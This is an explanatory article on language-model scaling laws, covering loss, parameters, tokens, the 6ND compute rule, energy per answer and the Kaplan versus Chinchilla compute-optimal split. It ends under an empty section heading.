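# Scaling laws for loss, parameters and data, compared with energy and cost measures of AI progress

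## Loss, parameters, training data and energy: the quantities and how they connect

Scaling laws are equations that use a language model's size and the amount of text it is trained on to estimate how well it will predict text. Researchers obtain them by training many models of different sizes, recording each model's error and fitting a curve to the results. Developers then use the curve to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. A separate line of research measures progress by the computation, electricity or money needed to reach a given level of ability, and by how that amount changes from year to year. Error falls slowly as models grow, while the resources needed to reach a fixed level of ability have fallen quickly, so the two literatures can seem to contradict each other. Comparing them requires only a few quantities, most of which are related by multiplication and division.

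### Tokens and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Capitals and spaces affect how text is split, and two models can split the same passage into different numbers of tokens because each has its own tokenizer, the software that splits the text.

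Given some text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which an illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The cross-entropy loss on this prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats, if the next token is "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53 nats, if it is "that". A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

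The loss L in a scaling law is the average of this score over all the tokens in a text that the model has not seen. Lower is better. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens was about 13.5% (e^−2), and a loss of 3 nats means that it was about 5%. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that gave all of them equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats.

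No model can reach zero loss on real text, because several words could reasonably follow a phrase like "So long and thanks for", and even a perfect predictor could not know which one the writer chose. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) therefore include a constant, E, in their equation for loss. They interpret this irreducible loss as the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that remains however good the model is. The reducible loss is the amount by which a model's loss exceeds E. Because E is estimated by fitting a curve and cannot be observed directly, its value is only as reliable as the fit.

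Losses from models with different tokenizers are also hard to compare. A tokenizer that splits text into fewer, longer pieces leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions to make, so the average loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole passage equally well. Jurafsky and Martin give this warning about perplexity, a common measure equal to e^L, and recommend it for comparing models that share a tokenizer.

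### Parameters and training tokens

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and N is how many it has. Nearly all of them are in matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Training changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss.

Studies differ in which parameters they count. Every language model has an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues leave it out of N, because models of different depths then fall on a single curve, while Hoffmann and colleagues include it. The choice can change the count greatly for a small model but hardly matters for a large one. Without embeddings, a standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, where the width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. One of the smallest models in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study had two layers and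 a width of 128, which gives about 390,000 parameters, and its embedding table had another 6.4 million. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters without embeddings and about 80 million in its embedding table.

The number of training tokens, D, includes every token the model processes in training, even repeats. Repeats are common even in runs that mostly use fresh text. In their largest run, which used 1.4 trillion tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues went through their copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times but used only about a fifth of their news collection.

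### Power laws

A power law is a relation y = k / x^α, where k and α are constants. Multiplying x by a given factor always divides y by the same amount, whatever the starting value of x. The exponent α determines that amount. Halving y takes a fourfold increase in x if α is 0.5, and a 1,024-fold increase if α is 0.1.

The exponents for language models are small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, which means that doubling a model's size multiplies its loss by about 0.95. Halving the loss would require a model about 9,000 times larger.

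Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k − α log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. A power law is therefore a straight line on axes where each step multiplies the value by ten, and researchers can easily extend that line beyond their data. The extrapolation may be wrong, because a floor under the loss must eventually bend the line. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their own range but acknowledged that one had to come. In an equation with a floor, only the reducible loss, the part above the floor, follows the power law. If the floor is 1.5 nats and a model's loss is 2.5, halving the reducible loss lowers the total to 2.0, a fall of a fifth.

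### Operations: the 2N and 6ND rules

Computation links the size of a model to its cost. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition. The plural causes confusion because "FLOPs" usually means a number of operations, while "FLOPS" means operations per second. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021) distinguish the two in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*. Writing "FLOP" for an amount and "FLOP per second" for a speed avoids the problem.

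Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers whose work is mostly matrix multiplication. To process one token, the computer multiplies each number in a matrix by one input value and adds the product to a running sum. Each parameter therefore takes one multiplication and one addition, which is how *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts operations for a standard layer. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million parameters, so it takes two million operations per token. In a dense model, which uses all N of its parameters on every token, inference (running a trained model to produce answers) takes about 2N operations per token. For a sparse model, N counts only the parameters active for each token.

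Training costs three times as much per token. After the forward pass, which produces the prediction, comes a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for satellite data, sets out the count for one layer with n parameters:

1. The forward pass takes 2n operations.
2. Carrying the error signal back to the layer's inputs, so that earlier layers can use it, takes another 2n.
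3. Working out the change needed in the layer's own parameters takes a further 2n.

The sum is 6N operations per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the same rule by adding up the operations for every matrix in a transformer layer.

The rule has exceptions. The research group Epoch AI calculated that the backward pass can take one to three times as many operations as the forward pass, and checked this with software that counts operations. The first layer lowers the ratio because it has no earlier layer to send a signal to. Very small batches raise it because training updates the parameters only once per batch, which leaves few tokens to spread those operations over. The ratio is close to two for deep networks with large batches, and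 language models easily meet both conditions. By Epoch AI's count, the popular Adam method takes about 18 operations per parameter for each update. Spread over the half a million tokens in a typical batch of the 2020 study, that adds less than 0.001% to the total.

A larger omission is in attention, the step in which the model combines information from different tokens. Part of that computation involves no parameters, so 2N leaves it out. This part grows with the length of the text, but How To Scale Your Model finds that, for typical model proportions, it exceeds the rest of the computation only when the number of tokens is more than eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. For six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND.

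Their largest model, Chinchilla, makes a convenient worked case. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Older papers often measure training compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Chinchilla's training run took about 6,800 of them. Chinchilla was designed to match the training compute of Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters. Gopher's total is 5.76 × 10²³ operations by an earlier count and 6.3 × 10²³ by the fuller method of Hoffmann and colleagues, so a difference of about 10% between such figures means little.

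Running Chinchilla takes 2N, or 1.4 × 10¹¹, operations per token. Dividing the 6ND operations used in training by 2N gives 3D, so a dense model has to process three times its training tokens in use before inference has used as many operations as training did. For Chinchilla that is 4.2 trillion tokens, or 8.4 billion answers of 500 tokens each, which a widely used service can reach.

### From operations to energy

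A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A 100-watt bulb uses 100 joules every second, so in an hour it uses 360,000 joules, or 100 watt-hours. The distinction matters here because chip makers publish power in watts, while the electricity used to produce an answer is an amount of energy.

Hardware efficiency joins the two. Dividing a chip's speed by its power gives operations per second over joules per second. The seconds cancel, as Desislavov and colleagues spell out, and operations per joule remain. A chip that draws 500 watts and sustains 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, for instance, performs 5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. The energy for any computation is then its number of operations divided by this efficiency. For one answer:

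**energy per answer = tokens × operations per token ÷ operations per joule**

A 500-token answer, about 375 words, from the 70-billion-parameter model needs 500 × 1.4 × 10¹¹ = 7 × 10¹³ operations. At 5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, that hypothetical chip would use 140 joules, or 0.04 watt-hours, as much as the 100-watt bulb uses in 1.4 seconds. Dividing the training run's operations by the same figure gives about 1.2 × 10¹² joules, or 330 megawatt-hours.

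These simplified figures probably understate the energy used. They assume a fixed chip efficiency, but real efficiency varies with the workload. Desislavov and colleagues divide a chip's advertised peak speed by its rated power, which describes a chip at full use, though they consider this accurate enough for trends over many years. The calculation also leaves out the tokens in the question, the energy for moving data in and out of memory, the extra computation for long texts, and cooling. Counting only the tokens in the visible answer can also understate the energy, because many recent models generate reasoning tokens first. OpenAI counts and bills these as output, although the user does not see them as part of the answer. With 5,000 reasoning tokens, the same 500-token answer would take 1,540 joules, eleven times as much energy as without them.

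A 2026 overview by Epoch AI estimates the energy for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message at around 0.6 watt-hours, fifteen times the calculated 0.04 watt-hours. That estimate covers different models and includes a share of the energy used to develop them, so it does not test the calculation. It does suggest that 0.04 watt-hours is the energy for the multiplications and additions only.

### Two questions about progress

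In scaling-law studies, researchers vary the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D and record the loss L, while holding the model design, the kind of data and the training method as constant as they can. The resulting equation has no variable for time. It applies to one way of building models, and it describes how much a larger model or more text would have reduced loss at the time.

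The other literature covers how the resources needed for a fixed ability change over the years. That ability is usually defined as a score on a test, and everything else may change, including the training recipe. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how many operations it took in later years to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the number had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Because they counted operations, this figure excludes any gains from better chips.

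*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) combines a loss equation, which determines how much computation a given loss requires, with a separate efficiency term, which improves over time and determines how much energy that computation takes. The energy identity separates computation from efficiency in the same way for a single answer. A later system can match an old test score with less energy by generating fewer tokens, using fewer operations per token (most simply with a smaller model that is just as capable), or running on chips that perform more operations per joule. These gains multiply, so a system that halved both the tokens and the operations per token, and doubled the operations per joule, would use an eighth of the energy.

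## The first training sweeps: loss as a power law in size and data

Long before large language models, theorists had worked out how fast a model should improve with more examples. Most of their results gave a power law with an exponent of 0.5 or 1, so four times the data would at least halve the error. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues tested this on real tasks at Baidu, using roughly 50 years of GPU time. They found power laws in all four fields they tried, but with much smaller exponents than the theory predicted.

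For each task, they took a leading model design, shuffled the training data and drew samples, each roughly twice the size of the last. For each sample, they searched for the model size with the lowest error on a fixed set of held-out examples.

| Task | Error measured | Exponent for data | Error after doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | cross-entropy | 0.066 to 0.070 | about 95% of before |
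| Predicting the next character | cross-entropy | 0.094 | 94% |
| German-to-English translation | share of wrong tokens | 0.128 | 92% |
| Speech recognition | share of wrong characters | 0.30 | 81% |
| Image classification | share of wrong first guesses | 0.31 | 81% |

Language models improved most slowly as data increased. Halving the image classifier's error takes about nine times as much data, while halving the loss of a word-level language model takes tens of thousands of times as much.

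These exponents depend on whether model size is fixed or grows with the data. Translation models fixed at 17 million or 48 million parameters followed steeper curves (exponents of 0.36 and 0.30), but the curves levelled off as the models ran out of capacity. The exponent of 0.128 comes from increasing model size along with the data. For word-level models, the best size grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the amount of data.

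Hestness and colleagues trained language models with two quite different designs of recurrent network, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, and got almost the same exponent from both. A better design or training method lowered the whole loss curve without making it steeper.

### The 2020 sweep of transformers

Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, focused on transformers trained on text, and varied model size separately from data. Their training text, WebText2, came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. It contained 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, and they kept 660 million of those tokens for testing. The models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and the training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. A standard run consisted of 250,000 updates on about half a million tokens each,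 or nearly six passes through the full dataset.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" fits three laws, each for the case where only one resource limits the model. In the data law, D is the size of the training set in tokens, and it stays the same however many times training repeats the data.

| Limiting resource | Fitted law | Loss after doubling | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
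| Parameters, without embeddings | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | × 0.95 | about 9,000 times |
| Distinct training tokens | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | × 0.94 | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute, in petaflop-days | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | × 0.97 | about 1 million times |

The parameter law comes from models trained on the whole text collection nearly to convergence, the point where further training stops helping. For the data law, the researchers trained a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text and stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling. The compute law uses the best model size for each compute budget. The parameter law predicts a loss of about 2.30 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 2.19 for one with 3 billion. The large constants in these laws depend on the tokenizer, so only the exponents are worth comparing with other studies.

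A model's shape affected its loss far less than its size did. Kaplan and colleagues held the parameter count roughly constant and varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This effect is small compared with that of varying size a millionfold, but it is not negligible, because at an exponent of 0.076, lowering the loss by 3% through size alone takes nearly 50% more parameters.

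### One equation for size and data

In practice both resources are limited, so Kaplan and colleagues combined the parameter and data laws:

**L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D**

The equation reduces to the parameter law when data is unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to the data law when model size is unlimited, because the first term vanishes. Kaplan and colleagues also wanted a change of tokenizer to rescale the whole loss, and the penalty for limited data to shrink in proportion to 1/D once D is large. They had little theoretical support for this last requirement and relied mainly on how well the equation fitted. Size and data interact inside the bracket. Hoffmann and colleagues later gave each a separate term, though recent work has returned to the coupled form.

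Fitting all the runs gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. The fit was poor only for the smallest training set, where one pass through the data took 40 updates. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the equation gives a loss of 2.37 nats with 22 billion tokens of text and 2.32 with unlimited text. For a model ten times larger, it gives 2.12 with the same 22 billion tokens and 1.95 with unlimited text. Limiting the data therefore raises the loss by 2% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger one.

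This penalty measures overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text. It depends almost entirely on the ratio N^0.74 / D, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data to keep the penalty the same. Keeping it near 2%, about the size of the random variation between runs, requires at least roughly 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens, or 23 billion for a model with a billion parameters.

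### How the study reached its advice on spending compute

Avoiding overfitting is a different aim from getting the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. For that, Kaplan and colleagues needed to know how loss falls during training, and they reasoned as follows:

1. With plenty of data, the loss after S updates is close to (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76, where N_c and S_c are again fitted constants. The first term is the loss the model would reach if training went on indefinitely, and the second is the excess from stopping early.
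2. Training compute is 6 × N × B × S, where B is the number of tokens per update. With a fixed budget, a larger model gets fewer updates.
3. Adding tokens to each update helps only up to a critical batch size. They measured this limit and found that it doubles for every 13% fall in loss.
4. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero gives the best trade-off. At that point the second term is about 10% of the first (0.077 / 0.76), so training should stop with the loss about 10% above its eventual value.

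The calculation implied that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.71, and the training runs gave C^0.73. The batch size grew as C^0.24 and the number of updates as C^0.03, so the amount of data, which is the product of the two, grew as C^0.27. With ten times as much compute, the best model should therefore be 5.4 times larger and trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

Researchers at the time usually trained models close to convergence. By this calculation, a model 2.7 times larger, stopped at 10% above its converged loss instead of 2%, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. The best size is hard to locate precisely, however, because a model anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times that size needs at most 20% more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that data should grow about as fast as parameters.

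### Adding a floor

None of the three laws includes an irreducible loss, so each predicts a loss that falls toward zero. Kaplan and colleagues found that the laws would conflict long before then. If data grows with compute C as C^0.27, as they recommend, the data law allows the loss to fall no faster than about C^−0.03, while the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.050. The two lines cross at around 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

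"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that 1.7 nats might be roughly the entropy of text per token, but put the uncertainty in the position of the crossing at a factor of ten either way. The crossing seemed remote in 2020, but two years later Chinchilla's training run used about two-thirds of the compute at which it was predicted to occur.

Later in 2020 many of the same researchers looked for a floor in other kinds of data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on images, video, pairs of images and captions, and mathematics problems, with the same kind of loss. A power law plus a constant fitted all of these except the captions:

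**L = L_∞ + (x₀ / x)^α**

Here x is parameters, compute or data, and L_∞ is the floor. The exponent for parameters was 0.24 for images of 8 by 8 pixels, 0.13 for images of 32 by 32, 0.24 for video and 0.16 for mathematics. The best model size again grew as roughly C^0.7 in every field, but this agreement only weakly supports the earlier advice because both studies used similar methods.

Henighan and colleagues interpreted the floor as the entropy of the data and the rest of the loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This interpretation is right only if an unlimited transformer trained on unlimited data would match the true probabilities exactly. The best support came from 8-by-8 images, for which the estimated floor was 602 nats per image based on compute and 599 based on data. Models with about a billion parameters came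 within a few nats of that floor.

Interpreting the fitted floor as the entropy of the data worked less well for mathematics. Each problem has one correct answer, so the true entropy is zero, but on problems harder than those in training the fitted floor was 0.28 nats when estimated from model size and 0.14 nats when estimated from compute. A fitted floor can evidently include failures of the model as well as randomness in the data.

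They could not estimate a floor on the loss for text, even with results from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Researchers still estimate this floor by extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte of text, a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer. The best released model in its comparison, Kimi-K2, had a loss of 0.638. If the working value is right, about 7% of that model's loss is reducible.

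Forecasts of loss can be useful over a limited range even when the floor is uncertain. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the fit predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy.

### Which part of the loss follows the law, and why

A floor is the usual explanation for why loss falls more slowly in very large models. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, proposed that only one component of the loss follows a power law. They start from the rank of the correct token among all the tokens the model could have chosen, and split cross-entropy exactly into three parts:

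**loss = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence**

Error-entropy measures how widely the correct token's rank varies, and it is low when the correct token nearly always ranks first. Self-alignment is the mismatch between how often the correct token has each rank and the probability the model gives it at that rank. Confidence reflects the overall size of the probabilities the model gives to correct tokens.

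The researchers measured these parts in 32 published models with about 1 million to 70 billion non-embedding parameters. Error-entropy fell along a fairly straight line on logarithmic axes, while the other two parts showed no consistent trend. Error-entropy makes up nearly 90% of the loss in small models but a smaller share in large ones, which would explain the slowdown.

The evidence for replacing cross-entropy with error-entropy is weak, though. Across all the models, a power law accounted for 86% of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia text and 84% of the variation in cross-entropy. On C4, a collection of web text, the power law fitted cross-entropy better within both the Pythia and GPT-2 families. The models also differed in training data and tokenizers, so this was not a controlled sweep. Because Yan and colleagues fitted straight lines without a floor, they did not test whether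 their account fits the data better than the usual one.

A second paper from the same group at Tsinghua University, *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), makes it more plausible that the improvement is in ranking. It measured how often the correct token is the model's first choice. The negative logarithm of that share also follows a power law in model size, usually with an exponent close to that of cross-entropy. For the Pythia models on C4, the two exponents were 0.063 and 0.066.

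Neither result explains where the exponents come from, and Kaplan and colleagues listed the lack of a theory as their first caveat. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory for the data law. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. A model can learn to use a correlation only after seeing enough text to distinguish it from chance, so the distance it can exploit grows with dataset size D as D^(1/(2β)). As context length n grows, uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n^−γ. Together, these relations give a reducible loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

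The predicted exponents closely matched those of small transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. Because counting long word sequences directly is infeasible, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained transformers, so the test is not fully independent of the models. Their theory also does not explain the parameter law.

### Better recipes and useful abilities

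A sweep measures the effect of size or data under one training recipe, so its exponents don't show how much a better recipe would lower the loss. The smaller the exponents, the more that improvement matters. In the character-level models of Hestness and colleagues, switching to the Adam training method lowered the loss by about 5%. With an exponent of 0.094, the same reduction through data alone would have taken about 1.7 times as much text. However, the Adam models needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters.

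A lower loss also does not establish that a model is more useful. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on books and Wikipedia fell along with loss on WebText2, but they left open whether performance on practical tasks would improve too. Henighan and colleagues found some evidence that it can. When they retrained their image models to classify pictures, the error rate kept falling with model size even where the original loss had almost reached its minimum.

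Small improvements per token can also greatly improve the accuracy of a whole answer. Yue and colleagues point out that if each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all n tokens in a sequence are correct with probability p^n. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time would complete a 50-token sequence without error about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 61% for a model that gets each token right 99% of the time.

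## How to divide a training budget, and why two studies gave different answers

Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget can use a larger model or more training text, but not both. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into the model, and this advice shaped the largest models of the next two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet each was trained on 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate. By their estimate, a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text.

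### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to about 500 billion tokens. They counted embedding parameters in N, which turned out to matter. They applied three methods to these runs to estimate the compute-optimal split, the combination of N and D that gives the lowest loss for a given C.

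One method used whole training curves. The researchers trained each model size four times, with the longest schedule covering 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. In each run they gradually lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak; this rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. Power laws fitted to these points gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

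Another method fixed the compute in advance. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the researchers trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run used the full budget. The smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text, so the final loss was lowest at a size in between. They fitted a parabola to the plot of loss against size for each budget and took its lowest point as the best size, which grew with compute C as C^0.49. The same procedure gave an exponent of 0.50 on the web text collection C4 and 0.53 on computer code.

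Finally, they fitted one equation to the final losses of all these runs:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Theoretical results for simpler settings suggested that both exponents would be about 0.5, so language models improve more slowly with size and data than that theory would predict. The fitted equation implies that the best model size grows as C^0.46.

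| Method | Parameters | Tokens | Best tokens for 1 billion parameters | For 67 billion | For 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 20 billion | 1.5 trillion | 21 trillion |
| Parabolas at fixed compute | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 20 billion | 1.7 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Fitted equation | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 27 billion | 4.1 trillion | 94 trillion |

The training curves and the parabolas both give a best ratio of 20 to 27 tokens per parameter, and 20 became a common rule of thumb. The equation gives fairly similar results for small models but about four times as much text at a trillion parameters, because a 0.04 difference in the exponent compounds over many factors of ten.

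Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this disagreement to a slowdown in the growth of the best model size at high compute. Their fitting method gave little weight to runs far from the curve, including many of the low-compute runs, so the equation mostly reflects the larger runs, where the best models were relatively small. None of the three methods accounts for the slowdown, and the researchers warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large budgets.

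### Deriving the split from the equation

The fitted equation leads to a formula for the best split:

1. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N). At a fixed budget the loss then depends on N alone: L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.
2. As N rises, the model penalty falls but the data penalty grows, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero: −αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0.
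3. Multiplying by N and putting D back gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
4. Solving for N gives N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Dividing C/6 by N gives D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)).
5. With these values, A/N^α and B/D^β both shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and so does their sum. The reducible loss, L − E, is therefore proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

The condition in step 3 means that, at the best split, adding 1% to the parameters lowers the loss by as much as removing 1% of the tokens raises it. If α and β were equal, parameters and tokens would both grow as the square root of compute. The fitted β is a little smaller than α, so the data penalty shrinks more slowly, and tokens have to grow slightly faster than parameters to keep the two effects equal.

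The exponent αβ/(α+β) is about 0.155. Ten times as much compute, divided well between parameters and data, therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. The total loss falls by a much smaller percentage. For a model at 1.94 nats, only 0.25 nats are reducible, so ten times as much compute would bring the total to about 1.86.

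The formula is more reliable than the constants that go into it. The best model for Chinchilla's budget has 32 billion parameters with the constants printed above, but 41 billion with the four-decimal exponents that Pearce and Song (2024) list in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. According to Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, the original constants also fit the runs poorly. Changing the form of the equation affects the result too. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of the two penalties to a further fitted power. The condition in step 3 stays the same, but the values of α and β change, and at the largest current budgets the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs from the original equation's by a factor of 100.

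### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. They had used three methods to estimate that the best size for that budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose 70 billion, which required less text than a smaller model would have.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
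| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Model penalty, A/N^α | 0.05 nats | 0.08 nats |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.25 nats | 0.16 nats |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 nats | 1.94 nats |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (harder reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Operations per token in use, 2N | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |

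Gopher was so large that nearly all of its reducible loss came from a shortage of text rather than from its limited size. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the loss by about 0.03 nats, but its additional data lowered it by about 0.09. Together, these changes reduced the total loss by only 3%, but the reducible loss by nearly a fifth. By the same equation, a model of Gopher's size would have needed about 750 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, which would have taken two and a half times Gopher's training compute.

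The 6ND rule gives Chinchilla's run 17% more compute than Gopher's, but at the fitted exponent that would be worth less than 0.01 nats.

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower on four. Its average beat the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected from the best model in June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's results. Its loss was lower than Gopher's on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on that result because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen some of the test passages.

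Some of the improvement came from changes other than the new split. Chinchilla also used AdamW, a variant of the Adam training method, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. In a separate test with a model of 680 million parameters, these changes clearly lowered the loss on their own. A comparison at 10²¹ FLOP isolates the effect of the split better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the best size they estimated from their training curves, and one of 4.7 billion, the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Both models had the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. However, this was a single pair of runs, and Gopher and Chinchilla are the only comparable pair at large scale.

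The saving in use is more certain because it follows from the model's size. Chinchilla needs a quarter of Gopher's operations per token and about a quarter of the memory for its parameters. If both models wrote answers of the same length on equally efficient hardware, Chinchilla would use about a quarter of the energy per answer. The new split improved the scores and cut the cost of each answer without better chips, though developers can correct a poor split only once.

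A model with a poor split between parameters and data can still outperform one with a better split if its training budget is larger. Google's PaLM, released soon after Chinchilla, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 768 billion tokens, using about five times Chinchilla's compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* that PaLM outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks. Their equation also predicts a lower loss for PaLM, about 1.92 nats compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. For PaLM's budget, they recommended 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, which would give a loss of about 1.89.

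*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures how much compute the older advice wastes by taking the ratio of a run's compute budget to the compute needed to reach the same loss with a good split between parameters and data. For Chinchilla's budget, Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a model of about 490 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, close to the proportions of Megatron-Turing NLG. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, a run with a good split could reach the same loss with between a seventh and a fifth of the compute, depending on how the constants are rounded.

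### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the earlier study advised favouring size over data partly because its learning-rate schedule made short runs look worse than they were. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, lowering the learning rate over about 131 billion tokens. To find the loss after fewer tokens, they measured it partway through a run, when the learning rate was still high. A run whose schedule ended at that point would have reached a lower loss.

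They showed that setting the schedule for over 25% more tokens than a run used made its loss noticeably worse, but they did not show that correcting the schedule changes the best split. The best split depends on how runs compare with one another, so if a poor schedule raised every loss by a similar amount, the same model size would still have the lowest loss at each budget.

They also pointed out that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million. The curve of best model size against compute bends, so small models can give a different exponent from large ones. Later work supported this suggestion much better than the one about schedules.

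### Removing the causes one at a time

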